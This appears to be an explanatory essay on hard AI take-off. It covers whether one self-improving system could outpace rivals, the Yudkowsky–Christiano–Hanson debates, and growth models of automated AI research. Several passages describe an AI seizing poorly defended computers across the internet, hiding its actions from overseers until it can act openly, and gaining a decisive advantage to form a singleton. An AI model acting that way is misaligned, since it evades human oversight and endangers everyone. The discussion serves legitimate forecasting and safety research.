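# Hard take-off in AI: could one system pull away from many before resources ran out?

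## What a hard take-off is, and why the number of agents matters

A hard take-off is a rise in AI capability from roughly human level to far above it, too fast for people or rival systems to respond while it is under way. In a soft take-off, the same rise is slow enough for both to respond. Writers on AI have argued since the 2000s about which to expect. The answer affects whether having many AI systems, controlled by many different people or groups, protects anyone against the worst of them.

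When OpenAI launched as a non-profit laboratory in December 2015, the journalist Steven Levy asked its founding co-chairs, Sam Altman and Elon Musk, whether giving AI away would also empower a "Dr. Evil". Altman answered that most humans are good and together contain the bad ones, and he expected the same of machines: "many, many AIs, will work to stop the occasional bad actors". He worried about a single AI a billion times more powerful than anything else, with nothing to counteract it. Musk agreed that "probably many is good". He said the best defence against misuse was to "empower as many people as possible to have AI" (quoted in Greenspun, 2023, *Elon Musk and the founding of OpenAI*).

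The blogger Scott Alexander replied within days. In *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), he granted that the plan suits a world where AI moves slowly from below human level to above it. Many systems of similar strength would then probably exist, people would have time to adjust them, and the main worry would be who controls them. In a hard take-off, Alexander argued, very little time separates the first useful AI from the point when nobody controls the AIs, so giving everyone a copy does no good and may do harm. He imagined a Dr. Good, who tests a design for as long as safety requires, and a Dr. Amoral, who skips the tests. Once Dr. Good publishes the plans, Dr. Amoral can download them and run the AI first.

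On 2 January 2016 a correspondent sent Musk a link to Alexander's post and asked for counter-arguments, and Musk forwarded the message to his co-founders. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* reproduces the thread. Ilya Sutskever answered within the hour and largely conceded the point. He wrote that if a hard take-off occurs and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, then open-sourcing everything makes it easy for someone unscrupulous with overwhelming hardware to build unsafe AI. As AI came closer, he added, "it will make sense to start being less open". Musk replied only "Yup" five minutes later. OpenAI (2024) quoted the exchange in a 5 March post answering Musk's lawsuit, but the main text left out the sentence about a hard take-off, which was Sutskever's reason for being less open.

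Sutskever's concession was about openness, and the founders still hoped that having many AI agents would provide safety. In March 2016 Greg Brockman, another co-founder, drafted an answer for a magazine's fact-checker in which "many agents with about the same capabilities" could keep any one bad actor in check. This argument depends on the agents' capabilities staying about the same. If a hundred equal systems each have 1% of the total capability, any rogue faces 99 times its own strength. But if one of them improves a thousandfold while the others stand still, it holds about 91% of the total. Capabilities do not really add up this way, but the calculation shows how little the number of agents matters once one is far more capable than the rest.

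### Three meanings of "fast"

People who predict a "fast" take-off may have any of three comparisons in mind, and they often talk past each other as a result.

The simplest way to define a hard take-off is by how long it takes. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* shaped much of this debate, sorted take-offs by the time from human-level AI to radical superintelligence. In Katja Grace's (2014) summary in *Superintelligence 6*, a slow take-off lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days.

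A take-off can also be fast compared with rivals, meaning that one project improves much more quickly than the rest. The economist Robin Hanson has argued that AI could make the world economy double in a matter of months, yet he doubts that any one project will outstrip all the others, as Matthew Barnett (2020) explains in *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*. If ten laboratories all double the capability of their systems every month, each improves about 4,000-fold in a year, but none gains on another. If instead one laboratory improves by 60% a year and the other nine by 20%, the leader is nearly 18 times ahead after a decade, even though no single year looks dramatic.

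"Hard" can also refer to speed compared with society's ability to respond. Alexander used this sense when he considered someone using AI to overpower a government. He reasoned that a government will probably step in if it notices a private actor a quarter as powerful as itself, so the challenger has to catch up before officials notice or act. Going from a quarter to parity takes two doublings, which gives the government two years if the challenger's power doubles every year, but only two weeks if it doubles every week.

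Two years may be too short for a state to respond if it reviews AI once a year and needs three years to pass a law, while a month might be enough if it already has monitors running and an agreed rule for switching machines off. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) warn that annual assessments will come too slowly if transformative capabilities emerge in the late 2020s, and recommend tracking several indicators in real time.

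A hard take-off is fast relative to rivals and society. Calendar time matters because lawmakers, armies and competing laboratories need time to act.

### Speed without a jump

Speed is also different from discontinuity, which is a sudden departure from the earlier trend. Grace measures a discontinuity by how many years the same improvement would have taken at the previous rate of progress. An AI system that delivered ten years' worth of progress overnight and then stopped improving would be a large discontinuity but not a take-off.

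Growth can be both smooth and extremely fast. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, calls a take-off slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. The world economy now takes a couple of decades to double, so even Christiano's "slow" take-off would be unlike anything in living memory. The essay *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* objects to the label for this reason. It suggests that a smooth take-off might even finish at an earlier date, because AI would be contributing to AI development throughout. A reader's comment under the essay gives an example. If full superintelligence needs only about three times as much training computation as the first transformative system, ordinary scaling could close the gap in a year without any sudden jump.

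*Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, part of a project to map disagreements about AI risk, separates these questions and compares the best-known positions in a table. The table includes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who made the classic case for a hard take-off, under the name "foom". An intelligence explosion occurs when AI speeds up AI progress so much that years of advances happen in months or less.

| | Intelligence explosion? | Jump around human level, without self-improvement? | Economic growth afterwards | Capability spread over many systems? |
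|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | Yes | Yes | Ever faster, with no significant intermediate doublings | No |
| Christiano | Yes | No | Ever faster, with complete doublings of about a year on the way | Yes |
| Hanson | No | No | Doubles every few weeks to months | Yes |
| Sceptic | No | No | Doubles over years or longer | Yes |

Christiano's row is the most relevant to the number of agents because it combines an intelligence explosion with many comparably powerful systems. This is possible because progress could speed up everywhere at once, leaving no project a chance to pull ahead. So even if AI improves explosively, one AI won't necessarily win.

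### Alexander's example, eleven years on

Alexander illustrated a hard take-off with an AI that is as smart as a cow on 1 January. By 1 February it has proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, and has started building a ring around the sun.

Part of that has now happened. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude, the company's AI (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He and Claude Found a Riemann Proof*, 2026). The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. By the next day, the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library had run their checks and declared full confidence in the proof (News Made Clear, *Lean community backs Anthropic mathematician’s Riemann hypothesis proof*, 2026).

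But nothing like a cow preceded it. OpenAI said in March 2024 that hundreds of millions of people were already using its free system. Quanta Magazine published *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* in April 2026. OpenAI solved the Erdős unit distance problem that May, and in July Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 disproved the Jacobian conjecture, a question about polynomial functions that had been open since 1939. IBM's *AI cracked the conjecture. Humans called the play* describes both as part of a string of such results that year.

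Claude had also tried to settle the Riemann hypothesis before and failed, as Anthropic describes in *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (10 August 2026). The hypothesis concerns where a certain function equals zero. Mathematicians had shown that at least 41.6% of these zeros lie where the hypothesis puts them, and an unreleased version of Claude raised the figure to 67.2%. In early September, Claude turned the 129-page proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form a computer can check, as SiliconANGLE reported in *Anthropic uses Claude to formalize proof of Fermat’s Last Theorem* (2026).

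The Riemann proof therefore does not by itself show that a hard take-off has happened. It followed years of visible progress, and more than one company was producing similar results. Proving theorems is also only one ability, while Alexander measured intelligence by the general "ability-to-get-things-done".

People can watch a field advance month by month and still misjudge how near the next big step is. When Anthropic published its August result, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* said that the Riemann hypothesis was "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago". The proof arrived about three months later. A society that misjudges progress in this way has less time to respond than it thinks.

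Gradual gains so far do not rule out a sudden rise later. Issawiki's *Soft-hard takeoff* describes a scenario in which AI improves gradually until it nears human-level general intelligence, crosses some threshold, and then takes off hard.

### Resources, leads and control

Compute means the chips that train and run AI systems, and the work those chips can do. AI R&D is the research and engineering that produces better AI systems. In the scenarios considered here, AI systems take over AI R&D and use compute to build successors that are better at it. Sarma and colleagues say the most relevant leading indicator of rapid capability gains is how much AI speeds up AI research. They add that the leading laboratories are best placed to track this, but that competition may make them reluctant to share what they find.

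A project's lead is how far it is ahead of the next one, measured in months or as a ratio of capability. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to override all opposition. In the discussion under Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a reader quotes Bostrom's test, which is whether the advantages are "sufficient for complete world domination". The holder could then set up a singleton, which *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level" that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the major features of its domain.

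A monopoly on a powerful technology may not give a country a decisive advantage, and a country that has such an advantage may still choose not to rule. From 1945 to 1949, only the United States had the atomic bomb. One reader in the same discussion suggested that it could have used its first few weapons to dominate the world. Another doubted this, because the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory, its army and most of its manufacturing in 1941 and 1942, and losing a few cities would not have crippled it. Alexander observed that America mostly failed to press its advantage.

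### The chain of claims

The fear that one AI system could overpower all the others before anything stopped it rests on four claims:

1. A threshold exists. Beyond some level of ability, AI capability rises far faster than it did before. Alexander's reasons for expecting this were partly evolutionary, since a small biological step separates chimpanzees from people.
2. The loop accelerates. Each improved system shortens the wait for the next, even though the remaining problems get harder.
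3. Resources do not stop it early. Compute, data and time for experiments hold out until the gains are very large.
4. Rivals cannot keep up. They fail to copy the leader, to match its pace, or to combine against it in time.

These can fail separately, with different results. If the loop accelerates but rivals keep pace, people may face a take-off too fast for them to steer, with many superhuman systems still checking one another much as Altman hoped. If resources run short early, the leader's progress stalls, and the outcome depends on whether its lead is already decisive.

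The full scenario requires all four claims to be true, so moderate doubts about each add up. Someone who gives each claim a 70% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the full scenario about a 24% chance. At 90% each, the figure is about 66%.

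## Is there a threshold beyond which capability jumps?

The first claim in the argument is that AI capability rises far faster once it passes some level. Its defenders have at least four different thresholds in mind, and evidence for one is often irrelevant to the others.

### Four thresholds

Some people expect that AI systems are missing a feature of design that makes a mind general, and that without it they can handle only the kinds of task they were trained for. A system that gained this feature could work out how to do new kinds of task, much as a species that evolved while chipping flint went on to build nuclear reactors. Good evidence for this view would be a small change in design after which many unrelated abilities improve together, by much more than any added compute explains. Abilities that arrive one by one over several years count against it.

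Others mean automated research, the point at which AI systems can do AI R&D without people. This takes skill at only one job, so a system might reach it while still poor at much else. A laboratory could watch for it by tracking whether the hours of human work behind each improvement fall towards zero.

Once AI systems do the research, the returns to research effort, or r, measure whether their growing workforce outpaces the rising difficulty of finding new ideas. Each doubling of capability takes less time than the last if r is above 1, and more time if it is below 1. We need to see several doublings to tell which is happening, since a single fast year may have other causes. Capability doesn't jump when r passes 1, because at 1.01 each doubling is only slightly faster than the one before.

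A new method may also exploit underused resources, such as existing computers or data. Capability could then jump without new chips. The evidence would be a large gain from new software on existing machines, followed by a return to the earlier pace once the method is making full use of those resources.

These thresholds need not be crossed at the same time. A missing ingredient could produce a jump without any self-improvement, while automated research with r below 1 would produce a burst of progress that fades.

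### Good's argument

The best-known argument for a threshold comes from the statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good imagined a machine far better than the cleverest person at every kind of intellectual work. Because designing machines is intellectual work, this machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

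The first step of this loop is plausible. If people built a machine that is better at design than they are, it can presumably build something better than itself. But Good did not show that the improvements stay large. If each machine is 10% better than its predecessor, the fiftieth successor is 117 times as capable as the original. If the gain halves each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, the total gain never exceeds about 21%.

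The philosopher David Chalmers proposed the "proportionality thesis" as a premise to fill this gap. It holds that any increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. As evidence, Chalmers suggested that a fairly small difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person was enough for Turing to design a computer, while the average person would have designed nothing important.

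Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues that Turing's example is far too weak as evidence for proportionality. Turing worked at the start of computing, when easy discoveries were still available, so his example cannot show that gains stay proportionate through many rounds of self-improvement. Many of his contemporaries may also have been more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing computers. It is also not obvious that the gap in intelligence between Turing and an average person was small. These objections are serious, because Good's claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow has no support without proportionality or something close to it.

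Good probably also set the starting point too high. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) notes that natural selection produced human intelligence without foresight, so a designer need not surpass people at everything. As an upper limit, Yudkowsky imagines an AI equal to the mathematician John von Neumann, running fast and in many copies. If that AI could not build something better than itself, people could not either. His median guess was that an explosion would start well below that level. An AI need only be good at computer science, and could still be bad at charming people.

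Yudkowsky was less sure about any particular system. AI researchers had often built programs that combined design skill and brute search in amounts nobody had tried before, and none had set off an intelligence explosion. He therefore gave the next such program much less than a 50% chance of doing so, but thought it far more likely that one of them would over the following decades.

### What a nuclear pile can teach

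Yudkowsky used the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942, to make the question precise. Its behaviour depended on k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produced. The reaction dies away if k is below 1 and grows until somebody stops it if k is above 1. In Fermi's pile, k reached 1.0006 and the output doubled every two minutes.

The reaction grew that slowly because about 0.6% of the neutrons emerged after a delay, and the pile needed them to bring k above 1. If the immediate neutrons alone had brought k to the same 1.0006, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second, about 1,200 times as fast.

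A sharp threshold does not guarantee a sudden jump in AI capability. If each round of self-improvement yields 1.001 times the improvement of the round before, the improvement per round takes about 693 rounds to double. That is about four weeks if a round takes an hour, and nearly 58 years if it takes a month. A hard take-off needs large gains per round, short rounds, or both. Yudkowsky assumed both. He expected that an AI would make large gains by rewriting its own code or renting more computers, without waiting for new chip factories.

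He warned that uranium is not intelligent and that he was not arguing by analogy. Scott Alexander raised another difference in Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. A pile loses neutrons, but an AI keeps the improvements it finds, so any AI that can go on improving itself is above the threshold in some sense. Alexander imagined Elon Musk as an immortal computer program who takes a year to find a breakthrough that makes him slightly smarter. The next one might take longer, because he has already made the easiest discovery, or less time, because he is now smarter. Whether his progress speeds up or slows down depends on which effect is stronger, which is what r measures.

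### Is a smooth take-off an unlikely coincidence?

Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that a gradual take-off would need an improbable balance. Through most of history, whatever produced improvements stayed about the same. Natural selection improved brains without becoming a better process itself, and people added to human knowledge with brains that hardly changed. An AI that rewrites itself would use its gains to make further improvements. In the simplest case, growth would change from linear (y = mt) to exponential (dy/dt = my), as with compound interest.

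Yudkowsky reasoned that when a chain of such processes feeds back on itself, it should either peter out or explode. People could keep up only if diminishing returns were exactly strong enough, with bumps in exactly the right places, even as the AI moved to new hardware. He called this a keyhole and thought AI was unlikely to meet these conditions.

One reader objected that the equation contains no threshold between slow and fast growth. With a growth rate m of 0.05 a year, capability doubles every 14 years, and with m at 5, it doubles about every seven weeks. The equation equally allows every speed in between. The objection is right about that equation. A threshold appears only when the growth rate itself changes with capability, so that progress speeds up on one side and slows down on the other. Even then, a system close to the threshold changes pace gradually, over many doublings.

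Another reader asked how Yudkowsky could call a smooth path unlikely while saying that nobody could calculate the path. He replied that predicting exactly where an asteroid will go is much harder than estimating how small a gap it must pass through to hit Earth. That is fair, but the two sides dispute the size of the gap. The world economy has reinvested its own output for generations and has grown at a roughly steady exponential rate, without fizzling out or exploding. Yudkowsky answered in 2013 that people had never been able to reinvest in their own brains by enlarging them, speeding up their neurons or rewriting how they work.

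His 2008 argument also includes the clearest example of unused resources. He imagines an AI on a cluster of a thousand processors, improving itself so slowly that its current plans will take fifty years. It then takes over poorly defended computers across the internet, or rents capacity legally. Even if 10,000 times the computing power makes it only ten times as fast, its plans will take five years instead of fifty. Any later improvement to its code also runs on 10,000 times as much hardware.

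The leap in this example is large because the AI started with very little hardware. A system that already occupies much of the world's suitable hardware has far less left to take over. Yudkowsky suspected that the chips themselves also had unused capacity, since a processor performs about two billion steps a second while a neuron fires about a hundred times a second. A method that made good use of this speed could produce a jump in capability however many machines the AI was running on.

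### The argument from human evolution

The main evidence for a threshold that anyone has actually observed is the human species. Yudkowsky's argument from it runs as follows:

1. A modest amount of biological change separates people from the ancestors they share with chimpanzees. Human brains are about four times as large as chimpanzee brains, but the overall anatomy is much the same.
2. The gain in ability was enormous.
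3. Nothing in the fossil record suggests that the gains became harder to get. Natural selection took about 3.2 million years to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, and about 1.8 million more to reach *Homo sapiens*.
4. Engineers with foresight should find the climb no harder than natural selection did. A gene that improves fitness by 3% needs about 875 generations to spread through a population of half a million.
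5. An AI that redesigned itself would therefore climb the same slope much faster, and faster still as it improved.

The third step is the most important, and Yudkowsky defended it with an argument about brain size. A human brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy. If better wiring had let our ancestors do the same thinking with less energy, and further thinking had brought little benefit, their brains should have shrunk. They grew, so extra thinking must have remained worth the energy it used. Economists see the same pattern when more efficient lamps lead people to spend more on lighting.

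This is a good reason to reject the view that every small gain in intelligence needs ten times the hardware, at least up to the human level, but it establishes less about higher levels. Yudkowsky conceded that a fourfold increase in brain size gives almost no quantitative information about returns, and that selection for intelligence probably intensified over the period, so equal stretches of time may not represent equal amounts of selection. For the range above human intelligence, he instead argued from cognitive psychology that human minds are far from the best possible design, and that there is no known reason for the difficulty to rise sharply just above the human level.

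Alexander's *Should AI Be Open?* illustrates the same idea with a scale of the evolutionary work behind each species' intelligence. If nematode worms score 1, cows might score 90, chimpanzees 99, *Homo erectus* 99.9 and modern humans 100. Nearly everything that matters in practice happens between 99 and 100. Alexander thought the final steps were "a few stupid hacks", such as larger brains, held back by limits like the width of the birth canal. Computers have no such limits. He suggested that once researchers understood enough to build a cow-level AI, they might get the rest of the way mostly by simulating more neurons.

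The numbers illustrate Alexander's intuition and are not measurements. He also counted the rise from spears to nuclear weapons, which took only some tens of thousands of years. Over that period people's brains changed much less than their knowledge did, so most of the gain came from knowledge that each generation passed to the next. An AI trained on human writing gets much of that knowledge at the start, so it cannot get the same boost from it again later.

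Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, gave the most influential reply. Natural selection did not select for skill at science or technology in chimpanzees, so simple changes that would have greatly improved both could go unused for millions of years. AI developers want useful systems, so they will make such changes as soon as they can. Alexander compared the chimpanzee to a company that makes brilliant products but has forgotten to set up a sales department. Sales rise overnight when it finally sets one up, but a company that cared about profit would already have had one.

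In comments published with a conversation between him and Christiano (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), Yudkowsky answered that our ancestors evolved to make hand axes and outwit one another, and the resulting minds turned out to be general enough for nuclear physics. So at least one small change can open up many fields at once, and AI researchers could come across another.

I would be wrong to treat either reply as decisive, 

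since Christiano explains only how evolution could jump without AI doing the same, and Yudkowsky shows only that such jumps are possible. What divides them is whether half of the ingredient is worth having. If it is, developers will find it, sell it and improve it step by step. If it does nothing until it is complete, they will get no warning from its usefulness. *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, which examines Christiano's reply at length, reports only a small shift towards expecting a very fast take-off.

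### Would a weaker version come first?

Hanson doubts that any such ingredient exists. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects his 2008 blog debate with Yudkowsky on the matter. In Alexander's summary, Hanson expected AI to develop as industry did. Many people improved many technologies over decades, with gears leading to steam engines and steam engines to railways, and industrialisation did not happen at any single moment.

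The arithmetic supports Hanson if each innovation improves performance independently of the others. A thousand improvements of 0.7% each multiply performance about a thousandfold, and a project that lacks one of them is only 0.7% behind. But some innovations work like the digits of a combination lock, where having all but one is useless. Yudkowsky's example was AlphaGo, the program from Google's DeepMind that beat the best human Go players. He said it added little to existing AI technology, yet it broke the trend in Go performance. Small innovations can therefore produce a jump, at least in a single field.

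Christiano argues more broadly that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will build a slightly worse one, which would already transform the world and have almost as much effect on growth and military power. It follows that the most powerful AI will arrive in a world that weaker AI has already changed. The same reasoning applies to self-improvement, since an AI that is mediocre at it should precede one that is excellent.

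Yudkowsky accepted the first premise in a sense but disputed the second. An hour before Fermi's nuclear pile became self-sustaining, it was almost self-sustaining but produced very little power. An AI that could hide 95% of its actions might do nothing suspicious, to avoid getting caught, while one that could hide everything might act at once. Regulation could also keep useful systems, such as self-driving cars, out of the economy until a much more powerful AI no longer needed permission.

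Christiano responded by asking for a measure. He was willing to predict gradual change whether Yudkowsky chose the jobs that AI does, the money people pay for it or its test scores. The choice of measure matters a great deal. Alexander imagined an AI whose IQ triples every year. When it goes from 5 to 15, a minor journal publishes a paper about it, but when it goes from 66 to 200, it transforms society. Daniel Kokotajlo argues against using economic growth to define take-off speed, because people could lose the ability to change the outcome before growth accelerates.

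Much of the dispute is about how long before the stronger systems the weaker ones will arrive. Christiano's argument depends on a gap of years, while Yudkowsky thinks it could be days. Alexander sided mostly with Christiano. He wrote that someone who has walked a thousand miles along a gentle slope needs particular evidence to expect a huge cliff just out of sight, even after passing a few smaller ones. Christiano still put the chance of a fast take-off at about one in three.

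### How much evidence should such a claim need?

Thorstad's critique extends beyond Chalmers to the view that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. Ordinary exponential growth may be too slow for that. If intelligence doubled every two years, a thousandfold increase would take twenty years. Thorstad argues that such a strong claim starts out improbable and needs correspondingly strong evidence.

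He adds four reasons for doubt. Good ideas become harder to find, a single bottleneck can hold up the whole process, physical limits close off some routes, and intelligence rises more slowly than the computing power behind it. As an example of the first, American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s, and fewer than one in the 2000s. Fast growth can also end without warning. A famous model from 1960 extended the trend in world population, which would have reached infinity by 2026.

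To support the last reason, Thorstad points out that the number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. Few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction, exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in performance.

That finding depends partly on the scale. Chess ratings are logarithmic, and every 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds of winning by ten. A program that gains 400 points a decade therefore improves linearly in rating but exponentially in odds. Neither number measures how much more the program could do outside chess, so the evidence weakens simple extrapolations from computing power without ruling out a threshold. Thorstad also grants that AI systems sometimes gain abilities abruptly as they grow, but says nobody has turned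 this into a good argument for a substantial chance of an intelligence explosion.

*Rebooting the singularity* responds by defending a more modest hypothesis, that there will be a period of rapid technological progress once AI systems can contribute to AI research. This does not require machines thousands of times more intelligent than people. Other defenders note that progress need not slow as ideas become harder to find if the AI workforce grows fast enough to compensate. Thorstad does not treat rising difficulty as decisive and acknowledges that many models of an intelligence explosion already include it.

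Yudkowsky had rejected the one-sided burden of proof in 2013. He argued that anyone who expects AI to improve at a manageable pace is also making a claim about returns, one at least as hard to defend in detail. He has a point, since ignorance about the returns doesn't justify assuming that they are low, or that they are high. Thorstad's case succeeds against anyone who treats an explosion as the default, but it is compatible with a considerable probability that one will happen.

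### The thresholds in 2026

In 2021 Yudkowsky considered GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of the time, less intelligent and less deeply general than a chimpanzee. Five years later, Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude, and the communities that maintain Lean confirmed the proof. Many systems that people found useful appeared in between, which is closer to what Christiano expected than to a sudden jump from chimpanzee to human intelligence. Yudkowsky had allowed that systems trained like GPT-3 might follow a somewhat smoother path.

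The uneven abilities of these systems also count against a missing ingredient, or at least against a single ingredient that accounts for everything. Such an ingredient should have improved most abilities at about the same time. The remaining weaknesses could still share one cause, and fixing it would then remove many of them together. Progress so far would look the same whether or not they do.

Claude's work on the Riemann hypothesis shows how much the choice of measure matters. Its partial results showed progress in August 2026, but a measure that counted only a proof showed none until November. The partial results gave some warning of Claude's ability but didn't indicate when a proof would come.

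Uneven abilities could bring the threshold for automated research closer. Reed (2026) writes in *The Goodhart Singularity* that AI systems are starting to build themselves, and that the industry has moved from seeking general intelligence towards coding and AI research. Yudkowsky had similarly noted in 2013 that an AI with the general intelligence of *Homo erectus* might still be exceptionally good at programming.

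How suddenly research would speed up depends on how much of the work people still have to do. If they must do a tenth of it at their old pace, research can go at most ten times as fast, however quick the AI is. If they must do a hundredth, it can go at most a hundred times as fast. The limit disappears only when the human share reaches zero, so automating the last few tasks matters far more than automating the same number earlier. Christiano would reply that research is already extremely fast by the time people do only a thousandth of the work.

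Uneven progress is a reason to doubt the common inference, which Reed describes, that superintelligence in every field will arrive soon after AI research is automated. An automated researcher can most easily improve abilities that it can test, such as writing code that runs or proofs that a computer can check. It may make much slower progress on judgement in politics or business, where results take years and are hard to score. An AI could then be far ahead in some fields and ordinary in others, which might or might not be enough to overpower its rivals.

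The achievements of 2026 are weak evidence about r. Companies were adding chips, staff and money while their systems improved, so a remarkable result could come from larger inputs, better returns or both. To separate the two causes, researchers have to compare the pace of improvement with the effort behind it over several doublings.

Unused resources are easier to find in some fields than in others. Proving a theorem doesn't require a laboratory, and much of the mathematics a proof draws on may have been in print for decades, so an AI that reasons well enough can use it at once. In medicine or engineering, the AI may also find overlooked results in old papers, but eventually someone has to run an experiment.

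## How a self-improving loop speeds up

The argument's second claim is that each improved AI system shortens the wait for the next. Better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, which speeds up progress. But researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so later improvements take more work.

A toy model in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) shows how these two effects compete. At the start, one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers contain enough new ideas to double the software's efficiency. After two months, the same chips can run two researchers. Suppose the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes eighteen. Two researchers need three months to write six papers, and four researchers need four and a half months to write eighteen, so progress slows down even though the workforce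 keeps growing.

Now suppose the second doubling takes only three papers and the third takes four and a half. The first three doublings then take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months. If they kept shortening at this rate, infinitely many doublings would fit into the first eight months.

Ideas get harder to find in both versions. Since the workforce doubles each time, progress speeds up if each doubling takes less than twice as much work as the one before, and slows down if it takes more.

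### The growth equation

Economists describe this balance with an equation that Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain growth in whole economies. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, apply a version of it to AI:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) · E^λ

- A is software quality. It doubles, for example, when an AI system needs half as much compute to perform equally well.
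- dA/dt is the speed at which software quality rises.
- E is research labour, meaning the number of researchers, human or artificial, adjusted for how fast and how good they are.
- λ (lambda) is how much extra researchers help. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, they make it only 41% faster.
- β (beta) is how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, the same researchers achieve half the percentage growth each time software quality doubles.

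Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, E^λ / A^β. Doubling research labour (E) multiplies this rate by 2^λ, and doubling software quality (A) divides it by 2^β. With a fixed staff, the rate therefore falls as the software improves whenever β is above zero.

Full automation changes the equation because research labour now depends on software. If software becomes twice as efficient to run, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. E is then equal to kA, where k is a constant, and the growth rate becomes:

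k^λ · A^(λ−β)

This rate rises with A if λ is greater than β. The returns to research effort, r, are the number of times software quality doubles when research effort doubles. They equal λ divided by β, so progress speeds up when r is above 1. In the toy model, r is about 0.63 in the slowing version, where each doubling of quality takes three times as many papers as the last, and about 1.71 in the accelerating version.

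*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) derives a more general condition that also covers partial automation. The condition depends on how much faster research produces new improvements when existing software gets 1% better. Part of this effect is direct, since earlier discoveries can make later ones easier or harder. The rest comes through AI, because better software makes AI systems more capable and they then do more of the research. Progress accelerates without extra people or chips if the two parts add up to more than 1%. In Jones's equation, the direct part is (1−β)% and the AI part is λ% when research is fully automated, so the total exceeds 1% exactly when λ is greater than β.

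Progress could therefore slow down even if machines took over all AI research. In these terms, Good's argument is missing the premise that λ is greater than β.

Cunningham and colleagues also roughly estimated how strong the loop is today, using an index of capability that combines many AI tests. Progress would sustain its own acceleration if each one-point gain on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Judging from how much AI companies say their engineers have sped up, each point has raised productivity by about 9% since coding agents appeared. That is below the 15% needed, but it has been rising.

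### Estimating r from past progress

Nobody has fully automated AI research yet, so economists estimate r from years when people did most of the work. If software quality (A) and research labour (E) both grow at steady rates, the extra labour must exactly offset the rising difficulty, so λ times the growth rate of E equals β times the growth rate of A. Dividing the growth rate of A by the growth rate of E therefore gives r.

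Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated r for three fields of AI. They used the number of published papers as a proxy for research labour, and tracked software quality by the fall in compute or data needed to reach a given performance. Their central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9, all above the threshold.

The 90% intervals around these estimates are wide, running from 1.07 to 3.21 for language models, from 0.73 to 2.09 for computer vision, and from 0.38 to 2.71 for reinforcement learning, in which systems learn by trial and error. Only the interval for language models lies wholly above 1. Earlier estimates from the research group Epoch AI, which Forethought collected, also vary by type of software. The central estimates are 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a standard method for planning and scheduling) and 3.5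 for programs that solve certain logic puzzles.

Counting papers is a crude way to measure research. Language models rely on "residual connections", for example, which computer vision researchers developed, but a count of language papers omits that work. If the omitted fields grew more slowly than the counted ones, total research effort grew more slowly than the estimate assumes, and the true r is higher. Data on software quality are even sparser. Ho and Whitfill had only an average growth rate for each field, so they had to assume steady progress.

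### Seventeen months to a tenfold speed-up

Chan and colleagues used these estimates to calculate how quickly progress could accelerate after full automation. Averaged across the three fields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so r is about 1.39. The calculation then goes as follows:

1. The exponent λ−β is 0.39, so each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31.
2. Each doubling therefore takes about 76% as long as the one before.
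3. The first takes 4.5 months, roughly how long software improvements have recently taken to double training efficiency. The next ones take 3.4, 2.6 and 2.0 months.
4. Progress is ten times as fast after about 8.5 doublings, because 1.31 multiplied by itself 8.5 times is about 10.
5. Those doublings take about 17 months in total.

By then, progress that now takes a year would take about five weeks. Software quality would be roughly 370 times its starting level on the same chips.

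The calculation assumes that the first doubling takes as long as it would with mostly human researchers, so it leaves out the jump that could come at the start, when full automation would enlarge the workforce at once. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers can generate about ten trillion tokens, or fragments of words, a day. In one set of research tests, AI systems used about 500,000 tokens on tasks with an eight-hour limit. At that rate, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, compared with the thousands that leading companies employ. If the estimate is off by a factor of ten, the range is 2 million to 200 million. These figures assume that an expert-level system would cost no more to run than today's systems, but the first ones may cost far more.

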